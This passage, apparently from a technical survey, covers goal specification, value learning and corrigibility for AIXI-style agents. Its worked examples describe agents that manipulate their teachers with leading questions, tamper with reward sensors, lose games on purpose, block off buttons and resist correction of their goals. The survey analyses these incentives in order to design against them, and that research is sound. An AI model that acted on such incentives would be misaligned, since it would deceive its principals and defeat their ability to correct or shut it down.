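de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, proposed a way to carry a goal from an old model over to a new one. In Peter de Blanc's terms, an agent faces an ontological crisis when it adopts a model in which its goal may no longer be well defined. His example is an agent that has learned classical physics and tries to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it moves to a quantum model with no clearly defined atoms, it no longer knows how to score a state.

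His method applies to models with a finite number of hidden states. Both models must have the same actions and observations.

1. Look for a map from each state of the new model to a probability distribution over the states of the old one, and for a second map in the other direction.
2. Use the maps to make each model simulate the other. Translate a state into the other model, take an action there, and translate the result back.
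3. Choose the two maps that make these simulated predictions, and the predicted observations, as close as possible to what each model predicts by itself. The measure of closeness is relative entropy, which also appears in the proof of Solomonoff's theorem.
4. Score each new state by the average utility of the old states it maps to.

de Blanc tested this on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four squares, can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and wants to stand at the right end. Then it learns that there are five squares. The best of ten searches for a map matched the ends with the ends, the second square with the old second, and the fourth with the old third. The middle square mapped to the old second and third with a probability of about one half each. The right end therefore keeps its utility of 1, and the other squares stay at 0,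 as most people would expect. If the agent had instead scored the four squares at 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, the new middle square would get about 0.5.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it isn't computationally tractable for large models. Even in the corridor, the search sometimes settled on a worse map. He suggests that designers could write a utility function for one model they understand, then translate it to all the agent's other models before switching the agent on. AIXI would need a translation to every program in the mixture, and most of those programs don't have anything resembling a short list of states.

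Matching predictions also can't determine what the designers would have wanted. Suppose the old model has one kind of carbon, and the new one distinguishes carbon-12 from the heavier carbon-14. If both play much the same part in the agent's predictions as the old carbon did, the method will give them nearly the same value. But whether a diamond made of carbon-14 should count is a question about the goal, which the old utility function doesn't settle. *Ontology identification* compares this with asking whether a chimpanzee is a person. Once we think of minds as made of parts, we have to decide how much to value a mind that has some of the parts but not others.

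### Hypotheses that designers can read

*Ontology identification* suggests limiting the agent to hypotheses in a language that designers can read, such as dynamic Bayesian networks, which model how variables influence one another over time. Hibbard also used these networks. Such a language could still include a hypothesis for every computable sequence of percepts, even though not every program would count as a hypothesis. A utility function could then refer to the causes of pictures of diamonds, because the network represents causes explicitly.

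But a picture has more than one cause. If someone tapes a photograph of a diamond over the lens, the photograph causes the picture too, so the utility function must specify which cause counts. The network might also predict the world best by simulating another program that models it, and the diamonds would again be hidden inside that program. A realistic agent would need models at several levels of detail, with wings for aerodynamics and atoms for chemistry. According to the article, there is no known proposal for a theory of probability for such models, even for an agent with unlimited computing power.

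An agent that is unsure how to apply its goal after a change of ontology could ask its programmers, but it would need to recognize them. If it defines programmers in terms of carbon atoms and its new model contains only quantum fields, it may have as much trouble finding the programmers as it had finding the diamonds.

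## Can the agent learn its goal from a person?

Designers who can't write down a goal can give an AIXI-style agent many candidate goals and a rule for updating the probability of each from what a person says or does. They still have to specify what counts as evidence and whose goal the agent should learn. A mistake in either can give the agent a reason to manipulate the person teaching it.

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed such an agent, known as a value learner. In the notation used here, it chooses the policy π with the highest value of

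Σ over histories h of P(h | π) · Σ over utility functions u of P(u | h) · u(h)

The inductor supplies P(h | π), the probability of each complete history h under the policy π. P(u | h) is the probability that u is the right goal, given that history. The agent therefore scores each possible history using the beliefs about its goal that it would hold at the end of that history, so it can expect to gain by learning.

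Suppose a household robot has time for one job. Its owner wants either the floor swept or the attic sorted, each with probability 1/2. Sweeping is worth 10 if she wants the floor swept, sorting is worth 4 if she wants the attic sorted, and the wrong job is worth nothing. If the robot sweeps without asking, the expected value is 5. If it asks and does what she says, the expected value is (10 + 4)/2 = 7.

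But the robot could also ask a leading question, which she will answer with "the floor" regardless of what she wants. The value of this trick depends on the rule for P(u | h). If her answer defines the goal, the trick makes the easy goal the right one and is worth 10. If her answer is only evidence about the goal, the robot applies Bayes' rule. She would have said "the floor" whichever goal she had, so the probabilities stay at 1/2 and sweeping is worth 5.

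| What the robot does | Her answer defines the goal | Her answer is evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sweeps without asking | 5 | 5 |
| Asks honestly | 7 | 7 |
| Asks the leading question | 10 | 5 |

Dewey's formula allows both rules. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, worked out when some kinds of agents have an incentive to steer what they learn, and described an "indifferent" agent without that incentive.

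### Learning a utility function from rewards

In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter keep the reward signal but treat it as evidence about a hidden utility function. The agent takes one action, which leads to a state s. The principal, the person whose goal the agent should serve, sends a reward equal to the utility of s. The agent's sensor may distort this reward before the agent receives it as r. The agent then discards every candidate utility function that doesn't give s a utility of exactly r.

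This alone doesn't stop tampering. All the remaining candidates give the state a score of r, so the agent values each future by the reward it expects to see, as an ordinary reward maximizer does.

Everitt and Hutter illustrate this with a chess-playing agent that can reach a neutral position or lose. Both candidate utility functions value the neutral position at 0. The true one has probability 2/3 and values a loss at −1, while the false one has probability 1/3 and values a loss at +1. The agent loses on purpose and sets its sensor to read 1. Only the false function fits that reading, so the agent becomes certain that it was supposed to lose and values the plan at 1.

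In Everitt and Hutter's solution, the agent predicts its reward in two ways. Its model of the world, which includes the sensor, predicts what the sensor will read. Its beliefs about the utility function predict what an accurate sensor would read. The agent may take only actions after which the two predictions agree. If it loses and tampers with the sensor, a reward of 1 is certain under the first prediction but has a probability of only 1/3 under the second, so this plan is forbidden.

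They prove that under the permitted actions, the agent's expected beliefs about the utility function after seeing the reward equal its present beliefs. The value of an action a then simplifies to

V(a) = Σ over states s of P(s | a) · Σ over u of P(u) · u(s)

which doesn't contain the reward. Losing is now worth 2/3 · (−1) + 1/3 · 1 = −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral position. The designers don't need a list of the ways to tamper with a sensor, because the agent only has to compare its own predictions.

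The two predictions have to agree from the start whenever the sensor works properly, and the designers need to know some states where it does. Everitt and Hutter simulated an agent with ten candidate functions and 20 states, and two well-chosen states of this kind were enough. An ordinary reward maximizer in the same simulation always chose a sensor stuck at the maximum. But the theorem covers only one action and one reward. The method also removes the incentive to tamper but doesn't prevent every fault. For example, a sensor stuck at 0 passes the test in the neutral position because both functions predict 0 there.

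### Asking two parents for career advice

An agent that acts for longer can influence its evidence in less obvious ways. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and adopts whichever goal the parent names. A child with the banker's goal gets a reward of 10 for being a banker, while a child with the doctor's goal gets only 1 for being a doctor.

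They call a learning process uninfluenceable if the right reward function R depends only on facts about the environment μ, which the agent can discover but not change:

P(R | h) = Σ over environments μ of P(R | μ) · P(μ | h)

A process is unriggable if the reward function the agent ends up with, averaged over everything that might happen, is the same for every policy. Uninfluenceable processes are always unriggable.

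If the child knows that the parents agree, asking either one reveals a fact that was already settled, so the process is uninfluenceable. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child chooses a goal by choosing whom to ask. The household robot rigs its learning in the same way when it asks its leading question.

If the parents answer independently and each is equally likely to name either career, the process is unriggable but still influenceable. The child can't make the easy answer more likely by choosing which parent to ask, but that choice can still determine the goal.

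That can be enough for serious manipulation. In another of the paper's examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent normally gets a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the two reward functions so that it gets the reward if the other side wins. Each function still has a probability of 1/2, so the process is unriggable. But the agent makes the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

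A riggable process can also make the agent do worse by every goal it might adopt. Suppose asking the mother lowers the reward by 1 under both goals. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 it can get after asking the father. Yet asking the father would have scored one point higher under either goal. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an optimal agent with an unriggable process never makes such a sacrifice. Every riggable process leads to one after some relabelling of its reward functions.

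One proposal is to make the goal depend on what would have happened if the agent had followed a fixed default policy. An agent told to maximize "the reward that will be written in this envelope in an hour" can write the reward itself. If it is instead told to maximize the reward people would have written had they never switched it on, its own message gives it no information about what that reward is.

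Armstrong and colleagues tested this in a small grid, where an agent could walk to either parent, to some money or to a stethoscope. Each step reduced the agent's reward by 0.1. The counterfactual agent's default was to walk straight to the mother, so her answer counted as correct for both agents.

| Answers the agent expects | What the ordinary learner does | Value it expects | Its true value | Counterfactual agent |
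|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, though it knows her answer, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Avoids asking and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father because he is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the middle row, the ordinary learner knows what its parents would say. As long as it doesn't ask, its rule leaves each goal at probability 1/2, and half the banker's reward is more than the doctor's full reward.

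The counterfactual method makes any learning process uninfluenceable, but it doesn't fix a badly designed one. Before the process starts, the designers have to choose the right default and define "parent" and "asking" in terms the agent can apply. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so this protection conflicts with the wish to correct the agent later.

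### What a person's behaviour reveals

In inverse reinforcement learning, an agent infers a person's goal from what the person does. In 2016, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues turned this into a cooperative game that researchers now call an assistance game. A person and an agent act in the same world and share one reward function, but only the person knows it. The person can therefore choose actions that teach the agent, and the agent can ask questions or wait for more evidence before it acts.

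If θ stands for the unknown goal and b for something the person does, the agent updates by

P(θ | b) ∝ P(θ) · P(b | θ)

The factor P(b | θ) is a model of how people with different goals behave, including how often they make mistakes. Suppose the owner sweeps the floor herself instead of sorting the attic. If the robot assumes that people choose what they prefer 90% of the time, the odds that she prefers a clean floor rise to 9 to 1. If it assumes 10%, the odds become 9 to 1 for the attic. After ten such choices, the odds are about 3.5 billion to one for the floor under the first assumption, and for the attic under the second.

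Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued in 2018 that the agent can't also learn the model of mistakes from behaviour without further assumptions. They describe a person's policy as the output of a planner, which turns a goal into actions. Suppose a chess player leaves her queen where her opponent can take it. She may want to win and have overlooked the danger, or she may want to lose and have chosen well. Her move also fits a planner that ignores its goal, in which case she could have any goal.

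*What is ambitious value learning?* describes an idealized setting with unlimited data and computing power. Researchers could put a person in any simulated situation, with false memories of her life so far, and observe what she does. They would learn her whole policy, but their observations would still fit every combination of planner and goal that produces it.

A preference for simple hypotheses isn't enough for the agent to learn a person's goal. One hypothesis that fits all of the person's behavior is that they are a perfectly rational planner whose goal is to perform exactly the actions they perform. Describing this planner and goal takes only a few more bits than describing the person's policy, the rule that determines their actions. No other pair of planner and goal that fits the policy can be much shorter, because any such pair is enough to calculate the policy. So the universal prior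 gives this useless explanation nearly as much weight as any explanation can have, and perhaps more than the true one.

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a mathematical theory of agents, thinks that behaviour can reveal a goal after all. She scores each candidate utility function u for an observed policy by

(length of the shortest policy that does at least as well by u) − K(u)

Suppose a person's policy takes 1,000 bits to describe. A 100-bit goal scores 800 if the shortest policy that achieves it as well as the person does takes 900 bits. The goal "perform exactly these actions" scores about zero, because it takes about 1,000 bits to state, as many as the policy that achieves it. The opposite of the 100-bit goal scores badly too, because a very short policy, such as doing nothing, would probably achieve it better than the person does.

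A short program can also search through all possible plans for the one that best achieves u. If this program needs 50 bits beyond the description of the goal, and the search does at least as well as the person, the score of 800 falls to 50 or less. Kosoy accepts this objection and expects that a realistic measure must count computing time as well as program length. Her conjecture that an ideal agent's policy determines its utility function, up to local rescaling, was also false as she first stated it.

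Kosoy's score identifies an agent's goal precisely only if the agent pursues it extremely well, and a person who did so would have little need for an assistant. She suspects that designers could settle the remaining ambiguity about a person's goal arbitrarily, or have the assistant be cautious about it.

### Who is the person at the terminal?

The agent also has to know whose behaviour to learn from. *The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)* (Wyeth, 2026) points out that if the principal is defined as "the person typing at this terminal", a machine that seized the terminal would fit the description and become its own principal. Designers could add that the principal must be human, but they would then have to define a human for the agent, which is the diamond problem with a more complicated object.

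Kosoy has tried to define the principal by cause and effect instead. Her first proposal, Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance, relies on her own theory of which programs a universe is running, part of the infra-Bayesian framework in a later section. It treats people as programs and has the agent do the following for each hypothesis about the world:

1. Find its precursors, meaning all the agents that could have prevented its existence by behaving differently.
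2. Discard the hypothesis if any precursor is clearly not a human, an animal or an earlier AI, since such a world is probably a simulation built to deceive the agent.
3. Decide which of the remaining precursors are human.
4. Work out their utility functions and pursue a combination of them.

The owner's grandparents and the designers of the robot's chips are also precursors. To single out the user, Kosoy suggests starting the AI in a room with that person. The user sees everything the AI displays, and the AI watches the user through a camera. Each affects the other sooner and more strongly than anyone else does, and the AI can look for this mutual influence in its model of the world. The room must not contain any other agent, even a fly, because the AI might adopt that agent's goals instead.

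In her later proposal, superimitation, the agent takes the user's policy and pursues the same goals more effectively than the user could. It considers the user only as they were before it began to influence them, so it gains nothing by changing them. In Armstrong's terms, this is an attempt at an uninfluenceable process.

These plans are informal and rest on unfinished mathematics. Some hypotheses may imply that a certain person was bound to build the AI, in which case the question of what would have happened otherwise has no consistent answer, and the first step can miss that person. Kosoy has no concrete plan for recognizing humans in the third step. She also acknowledges that an agent confident it had found its user's goals would defer to the user only as far as those goals required. Still, the proposals show that the principal could be described briefly even if the principal's preferences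 could not.

### Teaching an agent that can interfere

Wyeth doubts that anyone will find a description safe enough to use. He argues that so many proposals fail because of one difficulty, which he calls the hard core of alignment.

Wyeth begins with a solution that would work if we had the technology. A machine would scan a person's brain and run the scan as a simulation, with the ability to pause the world while it thinks. It would largely share the person's preferences without anyone having to write them down. But Wyeth expects brain scanning to lag behind AI by decades, so a machine will have to learn these preferences instead of copying them from a scan.

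Wyeth thinks a machine can't learn a person's preferences from recorded examples alone, as it might learn to recognize cats, because preferences vary with the situation and don't show in any single snapshot. The machine has to learn how to act in a vast number of situations, which generally means trying things and seeing how people respond. It may need to be quite competent before it can learn even to care about the person, and by then it may be able to interfere with its teachers. People normally make learned systems reliable by using them, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it, but this fails if the agent can prevent the fixes.

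An agent that can interfere doesn't necessarily have a reason to. The robot that treats its owner's answer as evidence expects 7 from an honest question and 5 from a leading one. But suppose it has misunderstood its task slightly, and gives a weight w to the possibility that its goal is simply to do whatever she says, however it got her to say it. The leading question is then worth 10w + 5(1 − w), which is more than 7 when w is above 0.4. In general, if the easy job is worth E and the hard one H, steering her answer pays when

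w > H/E

If the easy job were worth 100, a weight of just over 4% would be enough. This supports Wyeth's claim that competence can amplify small errors in what an agent has learned, because a more capable agent may find goals that are far easier to satisfy. The owner could correct the error by explaining that she never meant the robot to put words in her mouth, but if the weight is above the threshold, the robot has a reason to avoid that conversation.

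Wyeth's argument gives weaker support to the claim that every approach must fail, because it depends on the order in which the agent learns things, and he says only that competence "may" have to come before caring. A system trained only to predict could learn a great deal about human preferences from existing records. Wyeth agrees that such systems are less likely to interfere with their training, but considers them much less useful. He also expects a competent agent with the wrong goal to learn to hide its thoughts from people trying to read them. His essay contains no theorem, and he hopes future work will produce an equation for the trade-off between competence and safety. He sees some hope in agents that are pessimistic about unexplored actions, or that defer to a human mentor.

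### Is the reward only a signal?

In July 2026, Wyeth and others announced AIXI Labs, a research organization that studies the risks of advanced AI through variants of AIXI. A critic replied that AIXI solves the wrong problem. In the critic's view, people use rewards to signal how they want an agent to behave, but AIXI's equation doesn't represent what they meant by the signal, so it is unsurprising that AIXI takes control of its reward. The critic argued that alignment is an assistance game, and that a theory of advanced agents should require the agents to solve that game.

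Cohen, Hutter and Osborne considered assistance games in their paper on reward tampering. According to the reply, they combined an agent that has unlimited learning ability with the crudest possible human signals. They also ranked hypotheses about the person's goal by analogy with AIXI, although AIXI doesn't solve the assistance game. And people know that they perceive the world only through their eyes and ears, but they still learn what others want.

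The point about eyes and ears seems right. If the agent covers the magic box with a sheet of paper marked "1", it knows that the camera would read "1" no matter how good the world was. An agent that treats the number as a signal from someone therefore learns nothing from it and gains nothing by the trick. Knowing how its hardware works helps such an agent recognize bad evidence.

Two months before the announcement, Wyeth had given a partial answer. He wrote that assistance games work if the agent reliably identifies the right human, and that human is either perfectly rational or makes only mistakes that the designers have specified exactly. Otherwise, the agent serves an idealized person rather than the real one.

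Suppose the household robot's model of its owner doesn't include the effect of leading questions on her answers. The robot then expects her to answer honestly however it phrases the question, so it has no reason to prefer or avoid a leading one. If the leading question is quicker, the robot asks it. It expects a value of 7 but gets 5 on average, because it sweeps the floor even when she wanted the attic sorted.

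The reply also points out that developers already treat reward as a signal. They first train a model on a large body of human text, which may make it easier to predict how the model will generalize. They then reward it through a relatively secure channel, over short episodes that people can judge fairly easily. According to the reply, developers will probably lengthen these episodes only if the signal continues to work, but Wyeth expects longer and more varied tasks to favour planning for the reward itself. The reply proposes settling the disagreement by looking for a sequence of agents that solve harder and harder assistance games until one starts to ignore the signal, as AIXI does.

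## Can the agent be made to accept shutdown and correction?

An agent that maximizes expected reward or utility will usually resist shutdown, because it can't gain anything more after it stops. Designers can remove this incentive by compensating the agent for what it loses, but the agent then has no reason to keep its off switch working. Other designs avoid parts of the problem, but none has a proof that covers an AIXI-style agent planning far ahead.

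### Why a maximizer blocks the button

Suppose the household robot expects a utility of 10 if it keeps working and 0 if its owner switches it off. She has a 1/2 chance of pressing the off button, and the robot can block the button beforehand, which lowers its utility by 1. Its expected utility is 0.5 × 10 = 5 if it leaves the button alone and 10 − 1 = 9 if it blocks it, so the robot blocks the button.

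In general, if continuing to run is worth V, blocking the button lowers the robot's score by c, and the chance of a press is p, the robot expects to gain by blocking when pV is greater than c. In this example, a chance of a press just over 10% is enough. This requires only that the robot give a low score to futures in which it has stopped, not that it fear death. AIXI would make the same comparison whether its hypotheses represent shutdown as a run of zero rewards or as the missing probability that Martin and colleagues interpret as death.

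The robot uses the goal it has to decide whether to accept shutdown, even if its owner wants to stop it because that goal is wrong. Uncertainty about the goal can give it a reason to defer to her, but not if the mistake is in the rule it uses to learn the goal.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists correction from outside. They study the simplest kind of correction, an off button, and list five criteria for the agent's utility function:

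1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or get someone else to press it.
4. It builds successors and helper programs only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its ordinary goal.

Soares and colleagues argue that if designers penalized the agent for deceiving people or blocking the shutdown button, it would search for ways to influence people that the designers' definition of "deception" doesn't cover. They compare the penalties to a refrigerating element added to fix a toaster that burns bread.

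### Compensating the agent for a press

Designers could instead give the robot some utility for shutting down after the button is pressed. The table compares three amounts, assuming the robot can also press the button itself, which lowers its utility by 1.

| Payment for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Block it | Press it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 9 | −1 |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| 14 | 12 | 9 | 13 |

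The robot leaves the button alone only if its reward for a button press is between 8 and 12. The less the robot loses by interfering, the more this range shrinks towards 10. A robot that expects too large a reward but can't reach the button might do harm on purpose to make people press it.

A fixed payment also stops working when the robot's prospects change. If the robot wins a lottery and carrying on becomes worth 100, then with a payment of 10, leaving the button alone is worth 55 and blocking it is worth 99.

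In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) proposed making an AI indifferent to an event such as its own destruction. In his scenario, someone sits with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy the AI at the first sign of defection. Unless the AI didn't care whether the explosives went off, it would have reason to take control of them or of the person.

Soares and colleagues analyse a version in which the payment follows the agent's prospects. Let Uₙ be the ordinary utility function, Uₛ a utility function that rewards shutting down, and a the agent's action before it learns whether anyone has pressed the button. After a press, the agent's utility is

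Uₛ + E[Uₙ | no press, a] − E[Uₛ | press, a]

The second term adds the utility the agent would have expected without a press, and the third subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down. The agent therefore expects the same utility whether or not someone presses the button. For the robot, the second term is 10, so leaving the button alone is worth 10 and blocking it is worth 9. After a press, the robot still does what Uₛ rewards, because its actions then can't change the other two terms.

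### What indifference leaves out

Suppose the wire to the button comes loose, and repairing it would lower the robot's expected utility from 10 to 9.9. The robot leaves the wire loose. Soares and colleagues prove that such an agent won't give up any expected utility, however little, to keep its shutdown mechanism working, so it fails criterion 4. If it writes software for construction machines, it won't make the slightest extra effort to ensure that they stop when someone presses the button. Even a huge penalty in Uₛ for machines that keep running makes no difference, because the compensation cancels it.

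The agent may also cause its own shutdown after bad luck. In another of their examples, a coin toss gives the agent a utility of 10 for heads and 0 for tails, so watching the toss has an expected utility of 5. The agent could instead build a small arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so E[Uₙ | no press, a] is now 10. The agent also expects 10 after tails, because the compensation is based on that figure. An agent that can't build an arm might commit itself to causing damage after every disappointment, so that people switch it off.

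Soares and colleagues suggest that counterfactual reasoning might fix this. The compensation would be based on what would have happened if the arm hadn't pressed the button. The coin would still have landed tails, so the arm would gain nothing.

They find the agent's neglect of the shutdown button harder to fix, because cancelling the losses from shutdown is central to the method. Criteria 4 and 5 also conflict, because maintaining a button takes time that the agent could spend on its ordinary goal. An agent that had to preserve the button, whatever else it gave up, might waste enormous resources checking it repeatedly. The designers also still have to define shutdown, which is difficult if the agent is halfway through constructing a building with heavy machinery.

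*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) describes a safety layer for making utility maximizers corrigible. Agents with this layer have an incentive to protect its key parts, and the paper proves that it works as intended in a large set of "non-hostile" universes. A hostile universe may contain forces strong enough to break the layer.

### Three ways to value a changed future

People may want to correct an agent's goal and let the agent keep running. Its response depends on how it values a future in which its goal is different. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) compares three possibilities, using the example of a chess agent that plays through a text interface. A bug lets the agent replace its utility function with one that always returns 1.

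Suppose the agent has ten games left and expects to win eight of them, with each win worth 1. After the replacement, it would no longer try to win and would lose all ten.

| Agent | Which goal scores the future? | Whose actions does it expect? | Keep the goal | Replace it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The goal it will have then | Those of its present policy | 8 | 10 |
| Ignorant | Its present goal | Those of its present policy | 8 | 8 |
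| Realistic | Its present goal | Those of the policy it will really have | 8 | 0 |

The hedonistic agent replaces its goal, and may then care only about surviving so that nobody can change it back. The ignorant agent is indifferent to self-modification because it doesn't foresee that changing itself will change how it acts, so it might ruin itself by accident. Only the realistic agent reliably preserves its goal. Everitt and colleagues prove that whatever changes it makes to itself, its actions remain optimal by its original goal, so designers don't have to add a penalty for self-modification.

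The theorem assumes that the agent knows which actions will modify it. A realistic agent might still falsify its inputs, like the cleaning robot that plans with its current reward function.

Suppose the designers find that they chose the wrong goal. They wanted the agent to teach beginners, and with the corrected goal it would win only two of the ten games. A realistic agent values the correction at 2 and keeping its old goal at 8, so it will sacrifice up to 6 wins' worth of utility to stop them. It judges every new goal by the old one, which is also why it rejected the buggy replacement. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that such an agent may modify itself so that it stops exploring or stops learning what people value.

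An ignorant agent lets its goal be changed only because it doesn't foresee the effects. Everitt and colleagues note that agents are typically ignorant when their designers assumed that actions can't affect the agent itself. AIXI's equation has this assumption built in. But AIXI can still predict that pressing an off switch will end its rewards, so it isn't indifferent to the switch.

### Double indifference for AIXI

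In 2016, Stuart Armstrong sketched a version of AIXI whose reward function people can replace through the agent's observations. The agent plans with its current reward function as though that function will never be replaced, which makes it ignorant in the sense above. Armstrong considers the agent corrigible but points out that it misjudges its own future rewards. To make its forecasts correct, the designers give it a compensating reward at each replacement, equal to the value it expected under the old function minus the value it expects under the new one.

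Any real program would have to estimate these values. If the agent can influence which estimator it will use, it can influence its compensation. In Armstrong's example, the agent's reward function is certain to change. One estimator predicts a reward of 1 under the old function and 0 under the new, so the compensation is 1. Another predicts 0 under both, so the compensation is 0. The agent's ordinary rewards are the same either way, so it prefers the first estimator for the higher compensation, whether or not that estimator's predictions are accurate.

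Double indifference adds a second compensation term, which cancels the compensation that the agent's future estimator would award and substitutes what the present estimator would have awarded. The agent then gains nothing by changing estimators to get more compensation. Armstrong warned that his arguments needed checking. The compensation terms seem to stay finite if the discount factor γ is below 0.5, which corresponds to looking about two steps ahead, but he didn't prove convergence in general. The method also gives the agent no reason to maintain the channel through which people change its goal.

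### Interrupting an agent while it learns

Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), consider a more limited problem. A warehouse robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to switch the robot off and carry it inside. If the robot counts these interruptions as part of its task, going outside seems worth only 0.5, so it learns to stay indoors.

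One solution treats an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's policy. When the operator asks for an interruption at step t, the robot follows the operator's policy with probability θₜ and its own policy otherwise. The random choice happens inside the robot, so the forced actions look like actions it chose.

An agent is safely interruptible if it still learns to act in the way that would be optimal if nobody were going to interrupt it again. For every rule about when to interrupt and every policy the operator might impose, this has to hold for some sequence of interruption probabilities θₜ that rises to 1. They have to rise gradually because constant interruptions could prevent the agent from exploring enough.

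Some ordinary learning algorithms are safely interruptible. Q-learning is one, provided the environment has finitely many states and the agent can always get from any state to any other. It estimates an action's value by assuming that the best available action will follow, even if the operator forces a different one. Sarsa, a similar algorithm, uses the action that actually follows, so it learns to avoid interruptions. A small change to its update rule corrects this.

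Orseau and Armstrong don't consider AIXI a good candidate for safe interruptibility in general computable environments, because it may stop exploring before it learns to act well. They use an agent by Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter instead. This agent acts on the first hypothesis in a fixed list that fits its history, and sometimes explores at random for increasingly long periods. With a slight modification, it is safely interruptible in every deterministic computable environment, in the weak sense that its average shortfall goes to zero. But its random exploration makes it dangerous in a world with traps.

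The theorem uses θₜ = 1 − 1/log(t + 1). With natural logarithms, a request at step 1,000 has a 14% chance of having no effect on that step, and a request at step 1,000,000 still has a 7% chance.

Orseau and Armstrong present the result as a counterexample to the worry that a superintelligent agent would resist shutdown. But their agent acts as if it won't be interrupted again, and they assume that its reward function is correct. They also show what happens if an agent takes interruptions into account. Suppose its discount factor is 0.5, and it can earn 1 per step on a route where an operator may interrupt it, or 0.9 per step elsewhere. Without interruptions, the route is worth 2 and the alternative 1.8. If interruptions succeed at least half the time, the route is worth at most 1.75, so the agent avoids it and the operator never gets to interrupt the agent.

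Permanent shutdown is even harder to handle, because it ends the agent's rewards. The agent can foresee this from its model of the world without having experienced it. Orseau and Armstrong also leave open how to handle scheduled interruptions. An agent that expects someone to stop it every night at 2 am should prepare its work for that, so it can't act as though the interruption will never happen.

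### Scoring deference above the task

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) rewards the agent for deferring to people and makes that reward count for more than anything the agent could gain from its task.

The paper first proves that maximizing a single reward can't guarantee corrigibility. In the environments it considers, the agent earns nothing after shutting down, and another action permanently sets the reward above anything it could earn without tampering. Some catastrophic states also carry positive rewards. The best policy tampers with the reward whenever it can, and avoids shutdown whenever continuing is worth more than zero. The proof extends to environments that depend on the whole history, so it applies to AIXI.

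Nayebi then defines a game in which an assistant can act at once, switch itself off or wait for a person's approval. The assistant's total score is a weighted sum of five scores. The weights below satisfy the paper's conditions if the task score lies between −1 and 1 and the impact score is always 0 or −1.

| Score | How the assistant earns or loses points | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting, −1 for acting at once or switching itself off | 7 |
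| Switch access | Loses points for changing the expected chance that the off switch works | 5 |
| Truthfulness | +1 if all its messages are true, −1 otherwise | 4 |
| Low impact | Loses points for changing how well it expects various other goals to be met | 3 |
| Task | Ordinary usefulness | 1 |

The assistant's total is at most −7 + 4 + 1 = −2 if it acts without approval, and at least 7 − 4 − 3 − 1 = −1 if it waits, since waiting leaves the switch alone. So it waits, however useful the action seems. Similar comparisons show that it tells the truth and keeps its impact low.

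In a single round, this guarantees all five criteria except the one about successors. It doesn't guarantee good results, because the person may approve a harmful action. Nayebi proves that the expected benefit is at least zero if shutting down is harmless and the person always refuses actions that are worse than shutdown.

The guarantee also tolerates small errors. With the weights above, the chance of a violation is at most 7/3 times the combined error in planning and in the learned scores. For this bound to stay below 1%, the combined error must stay below about 0.004 points.

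Repeated rounds are harder, because the assistant might give up points now to gain more later. The proof requires each safety margin to exceed everything that later rounds could add. According to Nayebi, designers can achieve this by adjusting the weights if γ is below 1/2, or below 1/3 for the impact score, but the true limit seems to be stricter. The margin for the impact score is smaller than that score's weight, w, while later rounds could add 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of all the weights. The top four weights alone add up to more than 4w, so γ must be below 1/9, which means the agent gives little weight to later rounds.

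For more patient agents, Nayebi proposes clipping the rewards. Shrinking all the scores in proportion wouldn't help, because the margins would shrink too. The bound on the chance of a violation also weakens very quickly as the number of rounds grows. With γ = 0.1 and ten rounds, the bound contains a factor of about 1.1 billion, so even tiny errors make it useless.

The results for repeated rounds also assume that any agents the assistant creates inherit its five scores. If an attacker can overwrite the scores, no general procedure can determine whether the resulting agent will ever violate corrigibility. To prove this, Nayebi takes an arbitrary program and constructs an agent that misbehaves only if the program eventually finishes. A procedure that worked for every agent would therefore solve Turing's halting problem. Designers may still be able to prove that a particular agent is safe, and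 Nayebi argues that checks over a limited number of steps are feasible for any agent.

An AIXI-style agent meets few of the assumptions behind the guarantee. The deference score would carry over because it depends only on the agent's action, but the scores for switch access and truthfulness depend on the state of the world. AIXI's hypotheses are arbitrary programs, so designers would need a way to find the off switch in each one, which is as hard as finding the diamonds.

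The game also assumes that waiting leaves the decision to a person. But the assistant can still choose, among true messages with equally low impact, the one most likely to get the reply that suits its task. An agent with AIXI's knowledge of people might be able to get almost any plan approved without lying.

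## Can caution about unfamiliar situations make the agent safe?

A cautious agent can plan for the worst that its plausible hypotheses predict, or ask a person what to do when those hypotheses disagree. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and others have designed AIXI-style agents that do one or both, and proved that these agents probably avoid disasters the person would avoid. The proofs assume that the truth is among the agent's hypotheses, and no computer could run the agents in their fully general form. The agents are also less able than AIXI to find plans nobody has tried.

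### Planning for the worst case

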